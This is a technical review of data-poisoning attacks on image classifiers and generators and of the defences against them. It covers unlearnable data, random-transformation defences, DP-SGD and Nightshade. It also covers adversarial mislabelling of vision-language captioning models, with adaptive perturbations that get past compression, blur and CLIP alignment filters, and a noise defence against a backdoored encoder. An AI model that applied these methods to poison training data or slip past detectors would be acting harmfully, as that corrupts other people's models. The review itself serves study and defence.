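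The first part requires the perturbation of class j to make the model classify a picture of any other class as j. The second part simulates training, in which the model is fitted to poisoned pictures with correct labels. A perturbation that can change the predicted class in this way overrides the pretrained features, whereas an EM perturbation only has to be consistent with them. The method starts with wrong classes that the surrogate easily confuses with the right one, then uses random ones, and ends with the least similar. Accuracy was 23.68% with the first stage alone and 14.40% with all three.

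BAIT also withstands JPEG compression unless the quality is very low. With a pretrained ResNet-18, accuracy was 17.12% at quality 50, where clean data gave 80.03%, and 27.48% at quality 20. At quality 10 it rose to 68.08%, compared with 73.95% for clean data. EM, an older poison, gave 74.46% at quality 10, so compression had removed its effect. BAIT's perturbations transferred fairly well when the trainer used weights pretrained on other datasets. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 20.58% with weights from CIFAR-100. The perturbations were weaker on harder tasks. Accuracy was 20.77% on CIFAR-100, about twenty times the rate of random guessing, and 24.91% on a dataset of 102 kinds of flowers.

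Wang and colleagues propose a different remedy, shallow semantic camouflage. When training the surrogate, they penalise differences between the channel correlations in its early layers on poisoned images and those in a frozen reference model on the clean originals. To lower this surrogate's error, perturbations must pass through early layers that behave much like pretrained ones and mislead the later layers. Wang and colleagues report that the method keeps data unlearnable when the early layers are frozen, and even after a special pretraining that makes those layers more selective.

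Cai and colleagues also tested FUSE on CLIP, a much larger extractor pretrained on pairs of images and captions, training only its last visual block and the pooling layer after it. Without training on CIFAR-10, the model classified 79.21% of the test images correctly. Training on clean images raised this to 90.52%, on EM images to 90.19%, and on FUSE images to 86.24%. Cai and colleagues take the loss of about four points relative to clean images, the largest among the methods they tried, as a sign that FUSE also affects such models. However, training on FUSE images still improved accuracy by seven points over the model with no CIFAR-10 training.

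## Random gradients and other random changes

"Random gradient" has no settled meaning in work on image poisoning. In image editing, a gradient is a smooth ramp from light to dark or from one colour to another, and the Hackaday commenter probably meant this kind. In machine learning, the gradient is the direction of change in a model's weights that raises its error fastest. A trainer can add random noise to this gradient, but unlike adding a ramp, that changes the training rather than the images.

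### A ramp leaves the perturbation in place

Suppose the trainer adds a ramp g to a poisoned picture x+δ. For a linear extractor,

F(x+δ+g) − F(x+g) = F(δ)

The left side is the difference the poison makes with the ramp, and the right side is the difference it makes without it. They are equal for every g, so choosing the ramp at random doesn't help. In the four-pixel example, the poison (2, 2, −2, −2) raises extractor B's output from 80 to 88 without the ramp (0, 10, 20, 30) and from 40 to 48 with it, a difference of 8 in both cases.

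The ramp shifts B's output by 40, five times as much as the poison does, but random shifts of this size won't necessarily mask the poison during training, because a classifier can learn weights that cancel out ramps. An extractor with the weights (−1, 3, −3, 1) outputs 0 for every straight ramp, 80 for the original picture and 8 for the poison, so the poison's share is still 10%. Larger images allow even more such weights. Nine numbers describe any straight ramp over a colour image (a starting level and two slopes for each of the three colours), while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. A linear classifier can therefore cancel out every ramp and still use nearly all the other information in the image, including nearly any poison that isn't itself a ramp.

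Multiplying the picture by a ramp h doesn't separate the original image x from the perturbation δ either, because h·(x+δ) = h·x + h·δ. If the ramp halves a pixel of 100 that has a perturbation of 2, the result is 50 with a perturbation of 1.

Any benefit would have to come from non-linearity or from using a new ramp on each pass through the training set. One non-linearity is clipping, which removes the perturbation wherever the ramp pushes a pixel past the maximum of 255, but also removes the photograph's detail there. Another is that networks set many negative intermediate values to zero. A ramp could make some of these values negative with or without the poison, so the poison would no longer affect them, but information about the picture would also be lost. Changing the ramp on every pass would make broad trends in brightness unreliable, so the classifier would stop using them. That helps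 if the poison's cue is such a trend, for instance if every dog picture is slightly brighter on the left.

None of the experiments described below lays a ramp over poisoned training images, so they don't test this reasoning directly. The closest ones use other random changes.

### Random sharpening against a poison made of blur

Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, tested random sharpening on CUDA, an unusual kind of unlearnable data that Sadasivan and colleagues introduced in 2023. The poisoner generates one random blur kernel per class (a small grid of weights for averaging neighbouring pixels) and blurs every training image with its class's kernel. A classifier trained on these images learns to recognise the blur. When Kim and Sandoval-Segura blurred the test images with the kernel of the correct class, the classifier reached 93.17%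 accuracy, compared with 6.38% when they used the kernel of another class. CUDA images are visibly blurred. The average change to a CIFAR-10 image, measured by the length of δ, is more than four times as large as with EM.

Sharpening every image with the same kernel s can't remove the cue. If k is the blur kernel of a class, sharpening the blurred image k∗x gives s∗(k∗x) = (s∗k)∗x, where ∗ stands for applying a kernel. Ten classes with ten different blurs therefore still have ten different filters after sharpening. Kim and Sandoval-Segura instead drew a new sharpening kernel at random for each image, so that images of one class would no longer share a filter. The centre weight averages 2.5 and each of the four neighbours averages −0.375. At those averages, the kernel leaves uniform areas unchanged and makes a fine checkerboard four times as strong.

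They then applied a low-pass filter. On CIFAR-10, the best setting kept the lowest 30% of frequencies along each axis, or about 9% of the coefficients. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean test images.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.34 | 74.41 | 81.76 |
| CUDA, untreated | 23.25 | 17.33 | 2.68 |
| CUDA, random sharpening | 29.01 | 27.27 | 6.34 |
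| CUDA, low-pass filter | 37.48 | 21.06 | 40.84 |
| CUDA, fixed sharpening and filter | 72.60 | 50.87 | 42.58 |
| CUDA, random sharpening and filter | 78.53 | 53.33 | 43.08 |

The full treatment gained about 55, 36 and 40 points on the three datasets. Randomness contributed little of this. Replacing the fixed kernel with a random one added six points on CIFAR-10, two and a half on CIFAR-100 and half a point on the ImageNet classes, where the filter alone produced nearly all of the gain. Kim and Sandoval-Segura suggest that sharpening restores information that the blur had weakened, while the filter removes the high frequencies that the classifier uses to recognise each kernel. The results fit this explanation, since neither step works well alone on the two smaller datasets.

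The result on ImageNet also depends heavily on the cutoff. Accuracy was 43.08% when the filter kept 5% of the frequencies along each axis, 39.64% at 10% and 8.76% at 20%. Kim and Sandoval-Segura tried a range of cutoffs and reported the best, which a trainer without clean test images could not have identified. They give no figure for clean images put through both steps, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from surviving poison rather than damage to the images. They also used only one architecture.

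On CIFAR-10 the same treatment raised accuracy from 31.05% to 87.03% on one-pixel shortcuts and from 18.41% to 67.23% on autoregressive perturbations. Against Regions-4, which adds a coarse grid of patches to each image, accuracy rose only from 14.04% to 23.17%. Broad patches pass through a low-pass filter, and sharpening hardly changes them except at their edges.

Random noise might also help, but the evidence comes from a different attack. Donohue (2026), in *A noise-based defense for stealthy backdoor attacks in large vision-language models*, a master's thesis at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, tested random changes against a *backdoor*, a hidden response that an attacker has built into a model. The backdoored encoder gives a picture with a faint trigger features close to those of a target the attacker chose, and gives other pictures normal features. Adding pixel-level noise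 to the input moved the features away from the target and made the attack succeed less often. Channel-based changes and geometric changes, such as rotating and scaling, had little effect. Donohue concludes that the trigger depends on fragile statistical patterns in the pixels. A smooth ramp adds no fine-grained noise, so there is little reason to expect it to help much. The attacker had also tampered directly with a finished encoder, so these results don't show whether noise would stop a clean encoder from learning something wrong in training.

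### Adding noise to the training gradients

The other reading of "random gradient" corresponds to an existing algorithm, differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Its designers, Abadi and colleagues, wanted to limit how much a trained model reveals about any single training example. Ordinary training computes a gradient g_i for each picture in a small batch and moves the weights against the average. DP-SGD first does two things to each gradient, which Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, write as follows:

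1. Clipping: ḡ_i = g_i / max(1, ‖g_i‖/C)
2. Noise: g̃_i = ḡ_i + N(0, σ²I)

The first step shortens any gradient longer than C to length C. The second adds an independent random number of typical size σ to every entry. With C = 1, the first step changes the gradient (3, 4), of length 5, to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves the gradient (0.3, 0.4), of length 0.5, unchanged. If the first gradient came from a poisoned picture and the second from a clean one, this step reduces the poisoned picture's effect on the weights from ten times the clean one's to twice.

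Hong and colleagues proposed this as a defence because poisoned examples in their experiments tended to have longer gradients than clean ones, pointing in a different direction. The difference was larger when they continued training a model that already fitted the clean data and so had short gradients on clean examples. They call any method that evens out these differences *gradient shaping*. It doesn't change the images, so its only drawback is lower model accuracy.

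They tested it on the feature-collision attack from *Poison Frogs!*, with a poisoner who knew the whole model. For each of 100 target pictures, they tried up to 100 poisons one at a time and counted a success if any of them worked. On CIFAR-10, with a small convolutional network, the attack succeeded on half of the targets under ordinary training. Clipping at C = 0.1 cut this to 21%, but the network lost 48% of its accuracy. A setting with noise of σ = 0.4 gave almost the same success rate, 21.21%, and the network lost 15% of its accuracy. Results were better on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, where clipping at C = 1 gave a success rate of 1.33% and the network lost 4% of its accuracy.

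A poisoner can get around clipping by adding more poisons, since ten clipped gradients that point the same way can still move the weights by 10C. Hong and colleagues tested this on records of customers' purchases rather than on images. With clipping alone, the attack succeeded on at least 94.67% of the targets at every setting, though the average number of poisons it needed rose from 1.08 to 5.43. Adding noise stopped most or all of the attacks, but the models lost too much accuracy to be practical. With σ = 0.4, the attack's success rate on a linear model fell to 7.14%, but the model lost about three quarters of its accuracy. With σ = 1, a small neural network was fully protected but lost 61% of its accuracy.

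The model the trainer started from also mattered. On the same purchase records, a single poison succeeded on 46.58% of targets when Hong and colleagues used ordinary training throughout. The rate fell to 17.81% when they used DP-SGD only for the later training, which included the poison, and to 16.67% when they used it only for the earlier training on clean data. When the attacker could add several poisons, starting with DP-SGD no longer prevented the attack, but the attacker needed an average of 3.47 poisons instead of 1.79.

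Clipping also failed against an attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, which repeated the same three pictures thousands of times to lower overall accuracy. The linear classifier fitted these pictures first and changed little afterwards. It lost 17.8% of its accuracy without a defence and 21.7% with clipping at C = 2. Hong and colleagues call this attack unrealistic because anyone looking through the data would notice the copies.

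The failure suggests that DP-SGD would also do badly against some unlearnable images, which Hong and colleagues did not test. An EM perturbation makes the error on its image nearly zero, so the image's gradient should be short. Clipping shortens only long gradients, so in a mixed training set it would reduce the influence of the clean images but not the poisoned ones.

### How a poisoner can plan for random changes

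Random changes to the images have an advantage over a fixed blur in that the poisoner can't know in advance which version the model will see. But if the poisoner knows the range of possible changes, a perturbation that works on average over the range may be enough. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced this method as *expectation over transformation*. They used it to fool finished classifiers. Write r for a random transformation, x for the original picture and y′ for the class the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the altered picture x′ that maximises

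average over r of [log P(y′ | r(x′)) − λ‖LAB(r(x′)) − LAB(r(x))‖]

The first term is large when the classifier assigns the transformed picture to y′ with high probability. The second, weighted by λ, penalises visible change. Athalye and colleagues measure this change in LAB, a colour space where distances roughly match perceived differences. At each step the attacker draws a few random transformations, computes the gradient through each, and moves x′ in the average direction.

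In the four-pixel example, averaging changes which perturbation the poisoner would pick. Suppose the trainer uses extractor C and blurs each picture with probability one half. The perturbation (2, −2, 2, −2) adds 4 without the blur and 0 with it, so 2 on average. The perturbation (2, 2, −2, −2) adds 4 without the blur and 2 with it, so the poisoner would pick it for its higher average of 3.

Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs and classified each under 1,000 random combinations of scaling, rotation, shifting, noise, and lightening or darkening. On average, the classifier assigned the attacker's class 96.4% of the time and the correct class 0.9% of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface, and the classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

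All the transformations in the photograph test have the form r(x) = Ax + b, where A is a grid of weights that mixes and scales pixels and b is an added pattern. Random ramps also have this form. An added ramp is a b, a multiplied ramp is an A that scales each pixel separately, and uniform lightening is a ramp with no slope. A poisoner who expected ramps could therefore include them in the average with little extra effort. However, Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation, so a trainer who varies the images more may force the poisoner to make more visible changes.

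Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, tried to make the range of random changes too wide for an attacker to average over. Their defence, BaRT, chooses up to ten transformations from a pool of 25 and applies them in random order with random settings each time the model classifies a picture. The pool includes swirling, zooming, noise, JPEG compression and colour changes. Each transformation was easy to defeat alone, but they hoped that no single perturbation could work against all the combinations.

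The reported results were impressive for their time. *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, an account that members of the team published with NVIDIA, gives an accuracy under attack of 36% on ImageNet with ten transformations, compared with 1.5% for an adversarially trained network and 0% for an unprotected one. The transformations lowered accuracy on clean images from 76% to 65%.

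For the attack in that evaluation, Raff and colleagues trained small networks to imitate the transformations and used the gradients of the imitations, because some transformations, such as JPEG compression, involve rounding and have no useful gradient. This weakened the attack. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT and attacked it in several ways on Imagenette, an easier set of ten ImageNet classes. Accuracy was 88.10% without an attack and 52.32% when the attacker used the imitation networks. It fell to 36.49% when the attacker treated the transformations as if they left the picture unchanged, and to 25.24% when the attacker used exact gradients wherever they existed and imitations elsewhere. The imitations did badly partly because each of their output pixels could depend only on input pixels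 fewer than eleven places away, while cropping and enlarging a picture moves pixels much farther.

Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest random defence they could. They used 33 transformations, all with usable gradients, and tuned the settings with an automated search. The defence would have looked successful against the standard averaging attack, which lowered accuracy on Imagenette only from 89.04% to 70.79%, but a better attack lowered it to 6.34%.

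The improvement came from making the gradient estimates less noisy. The standard attack computes the error separately for each transformed copy of a picture and averages the errors. The new one averages the network's outputs F first, and then maximises the gap between the highest-scoring wrong class and the correct class y:

max over j ≠ y of F_j, minus F_y

The attack also gives more weight to the gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, and it combines several running averages of past steps so the randomness in each step partly cancels out. These changes all made the attack stronger. With the running averages but the old error measure, accuracy fell only to 23%, and with the new measure but no running averages, it fell only to 51%. The attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off, which helps explain why weaker attacks had made random defences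 look safe.

On CIFAR-10, the tuned random-transformation defence kept 29.91% accuracy against the strongest attack, while an undefended network kept none. Ordinary adversarial training without random transformations did better, keeping 45.30%.

Both Raff and colleagues and Sitawarin and colleagues studied finished models, whose attacker can inspect the network and adjust the picture for as long as necessary. A poisoner has to work with a surrogate and hope for transfer, so the drop to 6.34% can't serve as an estimate of what poison would do. Averaging itself carries over more easily. A trainer who transforms the images afresh on every pass is minimising the average error over the transformations, and a poisoner can aim at that same average. In feature collision, the poisoner would minimise

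‖δ‖² + μ · average over r of ‖F(r(x+δ)) − F(t)‖²

where t is still the photograph of the fish. FUSE already does something similar with its random deletion of frequencies, without which it did not withstand the low-pass filter. This is a single poison and a single filter, but it shows that planning for random changes can work on training images as well.

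## Nightshade and the filters its authors tried

Shan and colleagues tested four defences against Nightshade, the tool that the Hackaday commenters were arguing about. The tests are relevant to the commenters' suggestion of a detector that finds poisoned images and leaves them out. They can't settle the dispute about blurring, because none of the four defences alters the pixels.

### How Nightshade builds its poison

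The poisoner chooses a concept to corrupt, such as "dog", and another to put in its place, such as "cat". Making the poison then takes three steps:

1. The poisoner takes a collection of captioned photographs and ranks the captions by how closely their text features match those of the word "dog". From the 5,000 best matches, the poisoner draws as many as the attack needs and keeps the photograph that belongs to each. The draw is random, so a trainer can't easily reconstruct the selection.
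2. The poisoner uses an image generator to make the same number of cat pictures from a plain prompt such as "a photo of a cat". These are the *anchor images*.
3. The poisoner pairs each dog photograph x with an anchor image a and perturbs the photograph until its features are close to the anchor's.

The last step looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖F(x+δ) − F(a)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x, x+δ) − 0.07, 0)

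The first term is the feature distance from the hook-and-fish attack. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) estimates how different two pictures look by comparing the features that a pretrained image classifier extracts from them. While this difference stays below 0.07, the second term is zero and the search only has to reduce the feature distance. At 0.09, the penalty is 0.02 × α. The original feature collision attack penalised every change to the pixels, however faint, whereas Nightshade penalises only the amount by which the LPIPS difference exceeds 0.07.

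The resulting photograph still looks like a dog and has a truthful caption about a dog, but its extracted features resemble a cat's. A generator trained on enough such image-caption pairs learns to produce cats when someone asks for a dog.

### Why about a hundred images can be enough

A hundred poisoned images can matter even to a generator trained on hundreds of millions, because it learns what a dog looks like mainly from images with captions about dogs or something related, and most concepts have few images. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of about 600 million captioned images, Shan and colleagues found that more than 92% of concepts each appeared with fewer than 240,000 images, or 0.04% of the total.

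The numbers are much smaller when a trainer updates an existing generator. If the update uses 100,000 new images, a concept that appears in 0.04% of them has only 40 clean images. A hundred poisoned images would outnumber those by more than two to one, yet make up only about 0.1% of the new data.

Scarcity explains only part of the figure. A poisoner can also corrupt a concept by captioning ordinary cat photographs as dogs, but this takes 500 to 1,000 images. Nightshade needs fewer partly because its anchor images resemble one another. Cat photographs from the web show different breeds, poses and backgrounds, so much of what the generator learns from one conflicts with what it learns from the next. Real poisons fall somewhere between two idealised cases. A hundred training steps of equal length move the weights by 100 step lengths if they all point in the same direction, but typically by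 only about √100, or 10, if their directions are unrelated.

### What the four defences caught

For the defence tests, Shan and colleagues made 300 poisoned images per concept. One defence uses a clean generator to compute the training error of every image and caption, then discards the pairs with the highest error. This makes sense because poison has to produce large errors to change the model much. At a false positive rate of 10%, the filter found 141 of the poisoned images (47%), leaving 159, which was still more than the attack needed.

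To make up for a filter with recall r, a poisoner has to upload 1/(1−r) times as many images. At 47% recall that is 1.9 times as many, which is hardly a deterrent. It rises to about nine times at 89% recall and a hundred times at 99%.

The filter removes more of the trainer's clean images than the poisoner's images. At these rates, in a set of 100,000 clean images and 300 poisoned ones, it would discard 10,000 clean images to remove 141 poisoned ones, a precision of about 1.4%. The loss filter can't easily do better, because web data contains many odd pictures and poor captions that also produce high errors.

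A second filter checks whether the caption fits the image. An *alignment model* such as CLIP turns both into features and computes a similarity score, and the trainer discards the pairs that score lowest. Many trainers already run this kind of check to remove bad captions. It had a recall of 89% against cat photographs crudely captioned as dogs, but again only 47% against Nightshade, at the same false positive rate of 10%.

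Shan and colleagues also looked for images whose training gradients were outliers, and found fewer than 32% of the poisoned ones. Hong and colleagues had been able to distinguish poisoned examples by their gradients when training small classifiers. Poisoned images may be harder to detect here because ordinary images on the web are so varied.

The remaining defence, recaptioning, replaces the images' original captions with new ones written by a captioning model. It lowered the attack's success by less than six percentage points. In hindsight this isn't surprising, since the original captions were already accurate. The photographs show dogs and the captioning model described dogs, so the trainer ended up with much the same pairs as before.

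### Why the alignment filter missed half the poison

Shan and colleagues attribute the alignment filter's failure to its feature extractor. The image encoder in a latent diffusion model learns to compress a picture so that a decoder can rebuild it, while an alignment model's extractor learns to match pictures with text. The perturbation targets the encoder and barely changes the features that the alignment model extracts.

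Let F be the generator's encoder and G the alignment model's extractor. If G(x+δ) ≈ G(x), the poisoned dog image matches its caption nearly as well as the clean one does, so no threshold on the alignment score can separate the two. The weak transfer that lets Nightshade past the detector would also make the poison almost harmless to a generator built on G instead of F, because that generator would receive the features of a dog with a caption about a dog. In the four-pixel example, the stripes (2, −2, 2, −2) add nothing to the output of extractor B, so B can't be used to detect them, but they also wouldn't harm a generator built on B.

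The Hackaday reply was right that poison is hard for a detector to recognise, but its explanation, that poison looks like normal variation, is incomplete because whether a perturbation looks normal depends on the detector's feature extractor. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer might build an alignment model that registers the perturbation, and leave this to future work. A team from British, German and American universities has since built LightShed, a detector trained on the poisoning tools. In *Light in the darkness*, TU Darmstadt presents LightShed as evidence that Nightshade is not reliable protection.

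### How much the attack weakens on other generators

The commenter who defended Nightshade conceded that it is less effective on different feature extractors. Shan and colleagues measured this with four generators: a latent diffusion model they trained from scratch, Stable Diffusion 2, the larger SDXL, and DeepFloyd, which generates pixels directly instead of working in a compressed space. They computed the poison on one generator, added 200 poisoned images to another's training data, and counted how often the second generator failed to produce the right concept.

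Across the table, the attack succeeded between 72% and 96% of the time. Its success rate dropped when the poisoner and the trainer used different generators, but given that range, by no more than 24 percentage points. A trainer who switched between these generators to avoid the attack would still have ended up with a badly corrupted concept.

The table probably makes transfer look better than it is, for two reasons. First, the test used 200 images, about twice what the attack needs, so each image could lose much of its strength before the success rate fell. A test with 50 images might have shown a steeper drop. Second, some of the extractors were similar. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, note that SDXL's image encoder has largely the same structure as the earlier Stable Diffusion encoder. This similarity can't explain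 the results with DeepFloyd, but it makes the table a weaker test of transfer across different feature extractors than the number of generators suggests. The perturbation had little effect on the alignment model, whose extractor is less similar because it was trained for another task.

Members of the same group, including Shan, were later more pessimistic about transfer. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) write that clean-label poison computed for one model is likely to have low impact on others. They give no measurement to support this, and it is hard to reconcile with a success rate of at least 72%, so the table is better evidence for these four generators.

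### A partial check from outside

All of these figures come from the team that built Nightshade and wants artists to use it. That is no reason to dismiss them, but an outside test is stronger evidence than another by the same team. Lee and colleagues at Korea University, Microsoft, KAIST and DeepAuto.ai tried the Nightshade attack while testing their own image encoder. They continued training a diffusion model on 10,000 images from LAION-Aesthetic and varied the share that was poisoned. They limited the change to any pixel value to 8/255 instead of using the LPIPS allowance. They counted the attack as successful when CLIP's similarity score between the generated picture and its prompt fell below 0.25.

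With the standard Stable Diffusion encoder, the attack succeeded easily even when only a small share of the images was poisoned. This supports the basic claim that a small number of perturbed images can corrupt a concept. It doesn't test the findings on the four defences, which Lee and colleagues did not repeat, or those in the transfer table.

They trained the standard encoder further on adversarial examples, so that a small change to a picture no longer moved its features far, and the resulting encoder resisted the attack. In another run they fixed the number of poisoned images at 100 and raised the limit on how much each image could be changed. The generator still resisted the attack at 15/255, where the perturbation is plainly visible, although the encoder had only seen changes of up to 8/255 in training. On two standard collections of clean images, the new encoder rebuilt pictures about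 as well as the old one, scoring better on three measures and slightly worse on LPIPS. Poison computed on the hardened encoder itself would be a harder test, because poison made for the standard encoder might partly fail simply because the features have changed.

### Attacking the captioning model instead

Recaptioning did little against Nightshade, but trainers have adopted it widely because it gives them better captions. Wu and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 13 well-known image generators, ten of which had enough information about their training data to compare. Among those ten, every generator since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023 had trained on captions from a *vision-language model*, a language model that accepts pictures. OpenAI and Google used their own captioning models, but the other developers used public ones, so a poisoner can often compute the perturbation on the same model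 the trainer will run.

Wu and colleagues' attack, *adversarial mislabelling*, does this. The poisoner takes a picture x_r of, say, a statue, and a picture x_t of a cat, and looks for

min over δ: Dist(φ(x_r+δ), φ(x_t)), with no pixel value changed by more than 16/255

Here φ is the captioning model's feature extractor and Dist measures the distance between features. The search is again for a feature collision, but it targets the captioning model's extractor instead of the generator's. The captioning model then describes the statue as a cat, and the generator trains on a picture of a statue with a caption about a cat, which is the kind of crude mislabelling that recaptioning was meant to remove.

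Nightshade perturbs an image so that its features no longer match its correct caption, while adversarial mislabelling perturbs an image so that a captioning model gives it the wrong caption. The table shows what the generator receives when the trainer recaptions a perturbed photograph of a dog.

| | Encoder's features still like a dog's | Encoder's features like a cat's |
|---|---|---|
| New caption: "dog" | Clean pair | Nightshade |
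| New caption: "cat" | Adversarial mislabelling | Caption and features agree |

The result in the bottom-right cell is deduced, not measured. If a perturbation shifted an image's features to "cat" in both extractors, the generator would learn to associate cats with cat-like features, which is harmless. Recaptioning would therefore work best against a Nightshade perturbation that transferred fully to the captioning model, and Nightshade survives recaptioning because it transfers badly.

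Wu and colleagues tested the attack on three public captioning models, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM. They counted a success only if the caption named the cat, did not name the statue, and matched the cat picture better than the statue picture according to CLIP. The attack succeeded on 71% to 73% of images from LAION-Aesthetics and on 89% to 93% of images from Photo-Concept-Bucket, a collection of detailed photographs. Wu and colleagues suspect that the plain backgrounds common in LAION-Aesthetics leave less room to hide a perturbation. Asking for a longer or shorter caption hardly changed the success rate.

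They then continued training three generators on the mislabelled images, using 125 for each of 25 concepts. When they prompted the trained models for a poisoned concept, Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed to produce it 95% of the time, SDXL 94% and FLUX 99%, compared with 9% for a clean Stable Diffusion 2.1. The choice of generator made little difference, as expected when the error is in the caption. For the same reason, changing the generator's feature extractor does not protect against the attack.

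Even smaller doses affected Stable Diffusion 2.1. The failure rate was 58% with 25 mislabelled images per concept and 82% with 50. However, the training set had only 12,500 images, so at 125 per concept a quarter of it was poison. The failure rate also counts any picture that CLIP does not classify as the right concept, whether or not it shows the concept the poisoner chose. A run from scratch by Wu and colleagues is more convincing on dilution. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on about 500,000 images, 2.5% of them poisoned, and got a failure rate of 97%, though they used 500 mislabelled images per concept.

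### Filtering a copy and training on the original

With adversarial mislabelling, unlike Nightshade, the trainer can filter a copy of each image, caption the copy, and train the generator on the unfiltered original with the new caption. This is possible because the perturbation only has to fool the captioning model. The filter can be crude, since it never touches the training images, as long as the captioning model can still recognise what the filtered copies show.

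Wu and colleagues tried this with JPEG compression, Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise on CogVLM and Stable Diffusion 2.1. They used the four concept pairs on which the attack had worked best. The table gives the percentage of poisoned images that received the wrong caption and the percentage of generated pictures that failed to show the poisoned concept.

| Filter on the copy | Wrong captions, basic attack | Failed pictures, basic attack | Wrong captions, adaptive attack | Failed pictures, adaptive attack |
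|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0 | 4 | 89 | 94 |
| Gaussian blur | 11 | 9 | 42 | 76 |
| Gaussian noise | 26 | 58 | 63 | 86 |

When the poisoner hadn't planned for these defences, JPEG compression solved the problem completely, and blurring nearly did. Adding noise left 26% of the captions wrong, or about 32 of 125 images. The generator then failed 58% of the time, in line with the earlier result for 25 mislabelled images. So a filter that stops three quarters of the poison can still leave the concept badly damaged.

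The adaptive poisoner looks for

min over δ: Dist(φ(JPEG(x_r+δ)), φ(x_t)) − α · sim(x_r+δ, C_t)

Because JPEG compression has no useful gradient, Wu and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation that the search for a perturbation could follow. The perturbation then had to work after compression, and the share of wrong captions under the JPEG defence rose from 0% to 89%. The same images also got past blur and noise more often, although the poisoner had planned for neither. Blur was the most effective defence, but 42% of captions were still wrong, enough to make the generator fail three times out of four. Nobody reran the test with a poisoner who had planned for blur.

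In the second part of the formula, which concerns the alignment filter, C_t is the caption of the cat picture and sim is CLIP's similarity score between an image and a caption. When the formula lacked this part, the alignment filter found all of the poison at a false positive rate of 5%, whereas filters based on image quality, caption quality and training error found 6%, 1% and 45%.

In both attacks, a perturbation computed for another model barely changes CLIP's features. A Nightshade image that shows a dog has a caption that mentions a dog, so CLIP gives it a high score and the detector misses it. CLIP gives a low score to a mislabelled image of a statue whose caption mentions a cat, which exposes the attack.

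An adaptive poisoner who wants to mislabel images must therefore fool both the detector and the captioning model. With the second part in the formula, the filter found only 6% of the poison, barely more than a trainer would remove by discarding 5% of the images at random. Wu and colleagues assume here that the poisoner knows every detail of the defence, including the alignment model.

### More expensive defences

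Wu and colleagues also tested two defences for well-funded trainers. One, DiffPure, adds noise to each image and then removes it with a diffusion model. It cut the share of wrong captions under the adaptive attack to 1.7%. But it also removed detail from the images, and the captions got worse. Their average CLIP similarity to the original images fell from 0.31 to 0.24, and more than a quarter of the training set fell below 0.2, the threshold at which trainers usually discard an image-caption pair. Purifying 50,000 images took over 26 days on one graphics card, or about 45 seconds per image.

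A generator trained on purified clean images did badly. When prompted for two small birds on rocks by the sea, it produced an image with no birds. This result overstates the drawback of purification, because Wu and colleagues trained on the purified images, and a trainer could use them only for captioning. The captions would still be weaker. Wu and colleagues also ran DiffPure with its published ImageNet settings and did not tune it to their data, so a gentler setting might have done less damage.

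The other defence captions each image with all three captioning models and picks one of the captions, as Nvidia does for its generator SANA. Captions with higher CLIP similarity to the image are more likely to be picked, and a temperature setting controls how random the choice is. When the trainer always took the best-scoring caption, the adaptive attack produced wrong captions for 99% of its images, more than without the defence, because the poisoner had already optimised the images for a high CLIP score and the selection therefore favoured the false caption. With the most random setting, 38% of the images got wrong captions, close to the one in three expected if the attack misled only one of the three models and each caption were equally likely to be picked. The generator still failed 60% of the time.

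A trainer with several captioning models could also discard images that get conflicting captions. Wu and colleagues did not test this, but it should work against the basic attack, which misled captioning models other than its target less than 1% of the time.

### Captioning models the poisoner can't inspect

To mislead unknown captioning models, Wu and colleagues computed the perturbation on eight public feature extractors together, minimising the average distance across them. Zhu and colleagues had used several surrogates in the same way against classifiers. The new images misled LLaVA 73% of the time and BLIP-3 81%, but CogVLM only 19%. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because CogVLM's extractor is newer and differs more from the eight surrogates. The drop is much sharper than any in Nightshade's transfer table, and it suggests that a trainer gains more from an unusual extractor than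 from one that is merely different.

The images misled two commercial captioning services, Microsoft's Azure AI 42% of the time and Google's Vertex AI 45%. A poisoner can submit each image to the service and publish only those that get a wrong caption. When Wu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on images selected this way, it failed to show the poisoned concept 82% of the time with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's. The paper's abstract reports these results as a success rate of over 73%. The selection is realistic, because it took about five queries per image and the services charge $0.60 and $1.50 per thousand captions, but the success rate leaves out the more than half of images that failed to mislead the services.

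These perturbations also withstood filters they weren't designed for. After blurring, 83% of captions were wrong, compared with 77% after JPEG compression and 70% after adding noise. The figure for blurring is higher than any success rate without a filter, so it probably refers to images that had already misled the captioning model. The alignment filter found 13% of the poison at a false positive rate of 5%. The eight surrogates included all four of OpenAI's CLIP models, so the poisoner may have trained against the detector's own extractor or a closely related one. An alignment model that differed from the surrogates as much as CogVLM did might have caught considerably more.

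## Noise, upscaling and regeneration against style cloaks

Nightshade is meant to change what a generator produces for a prompt such as "dog". Glaze, an earlier tool from the same Chicago team, cloaks pictures to stop a trainer from copying one artist's style. The artist is the poisoner. The trainer continues training an existing generator on a small set of the artist's pictures (*fine-tuning*), then uses it to make new pictures in that style. When someone scrapes the whole web, clean images dilute the cloaked ones. But in a set of twenty pictures by one artist, every picture may be cloaked, so the trainer has more reason to filter them.

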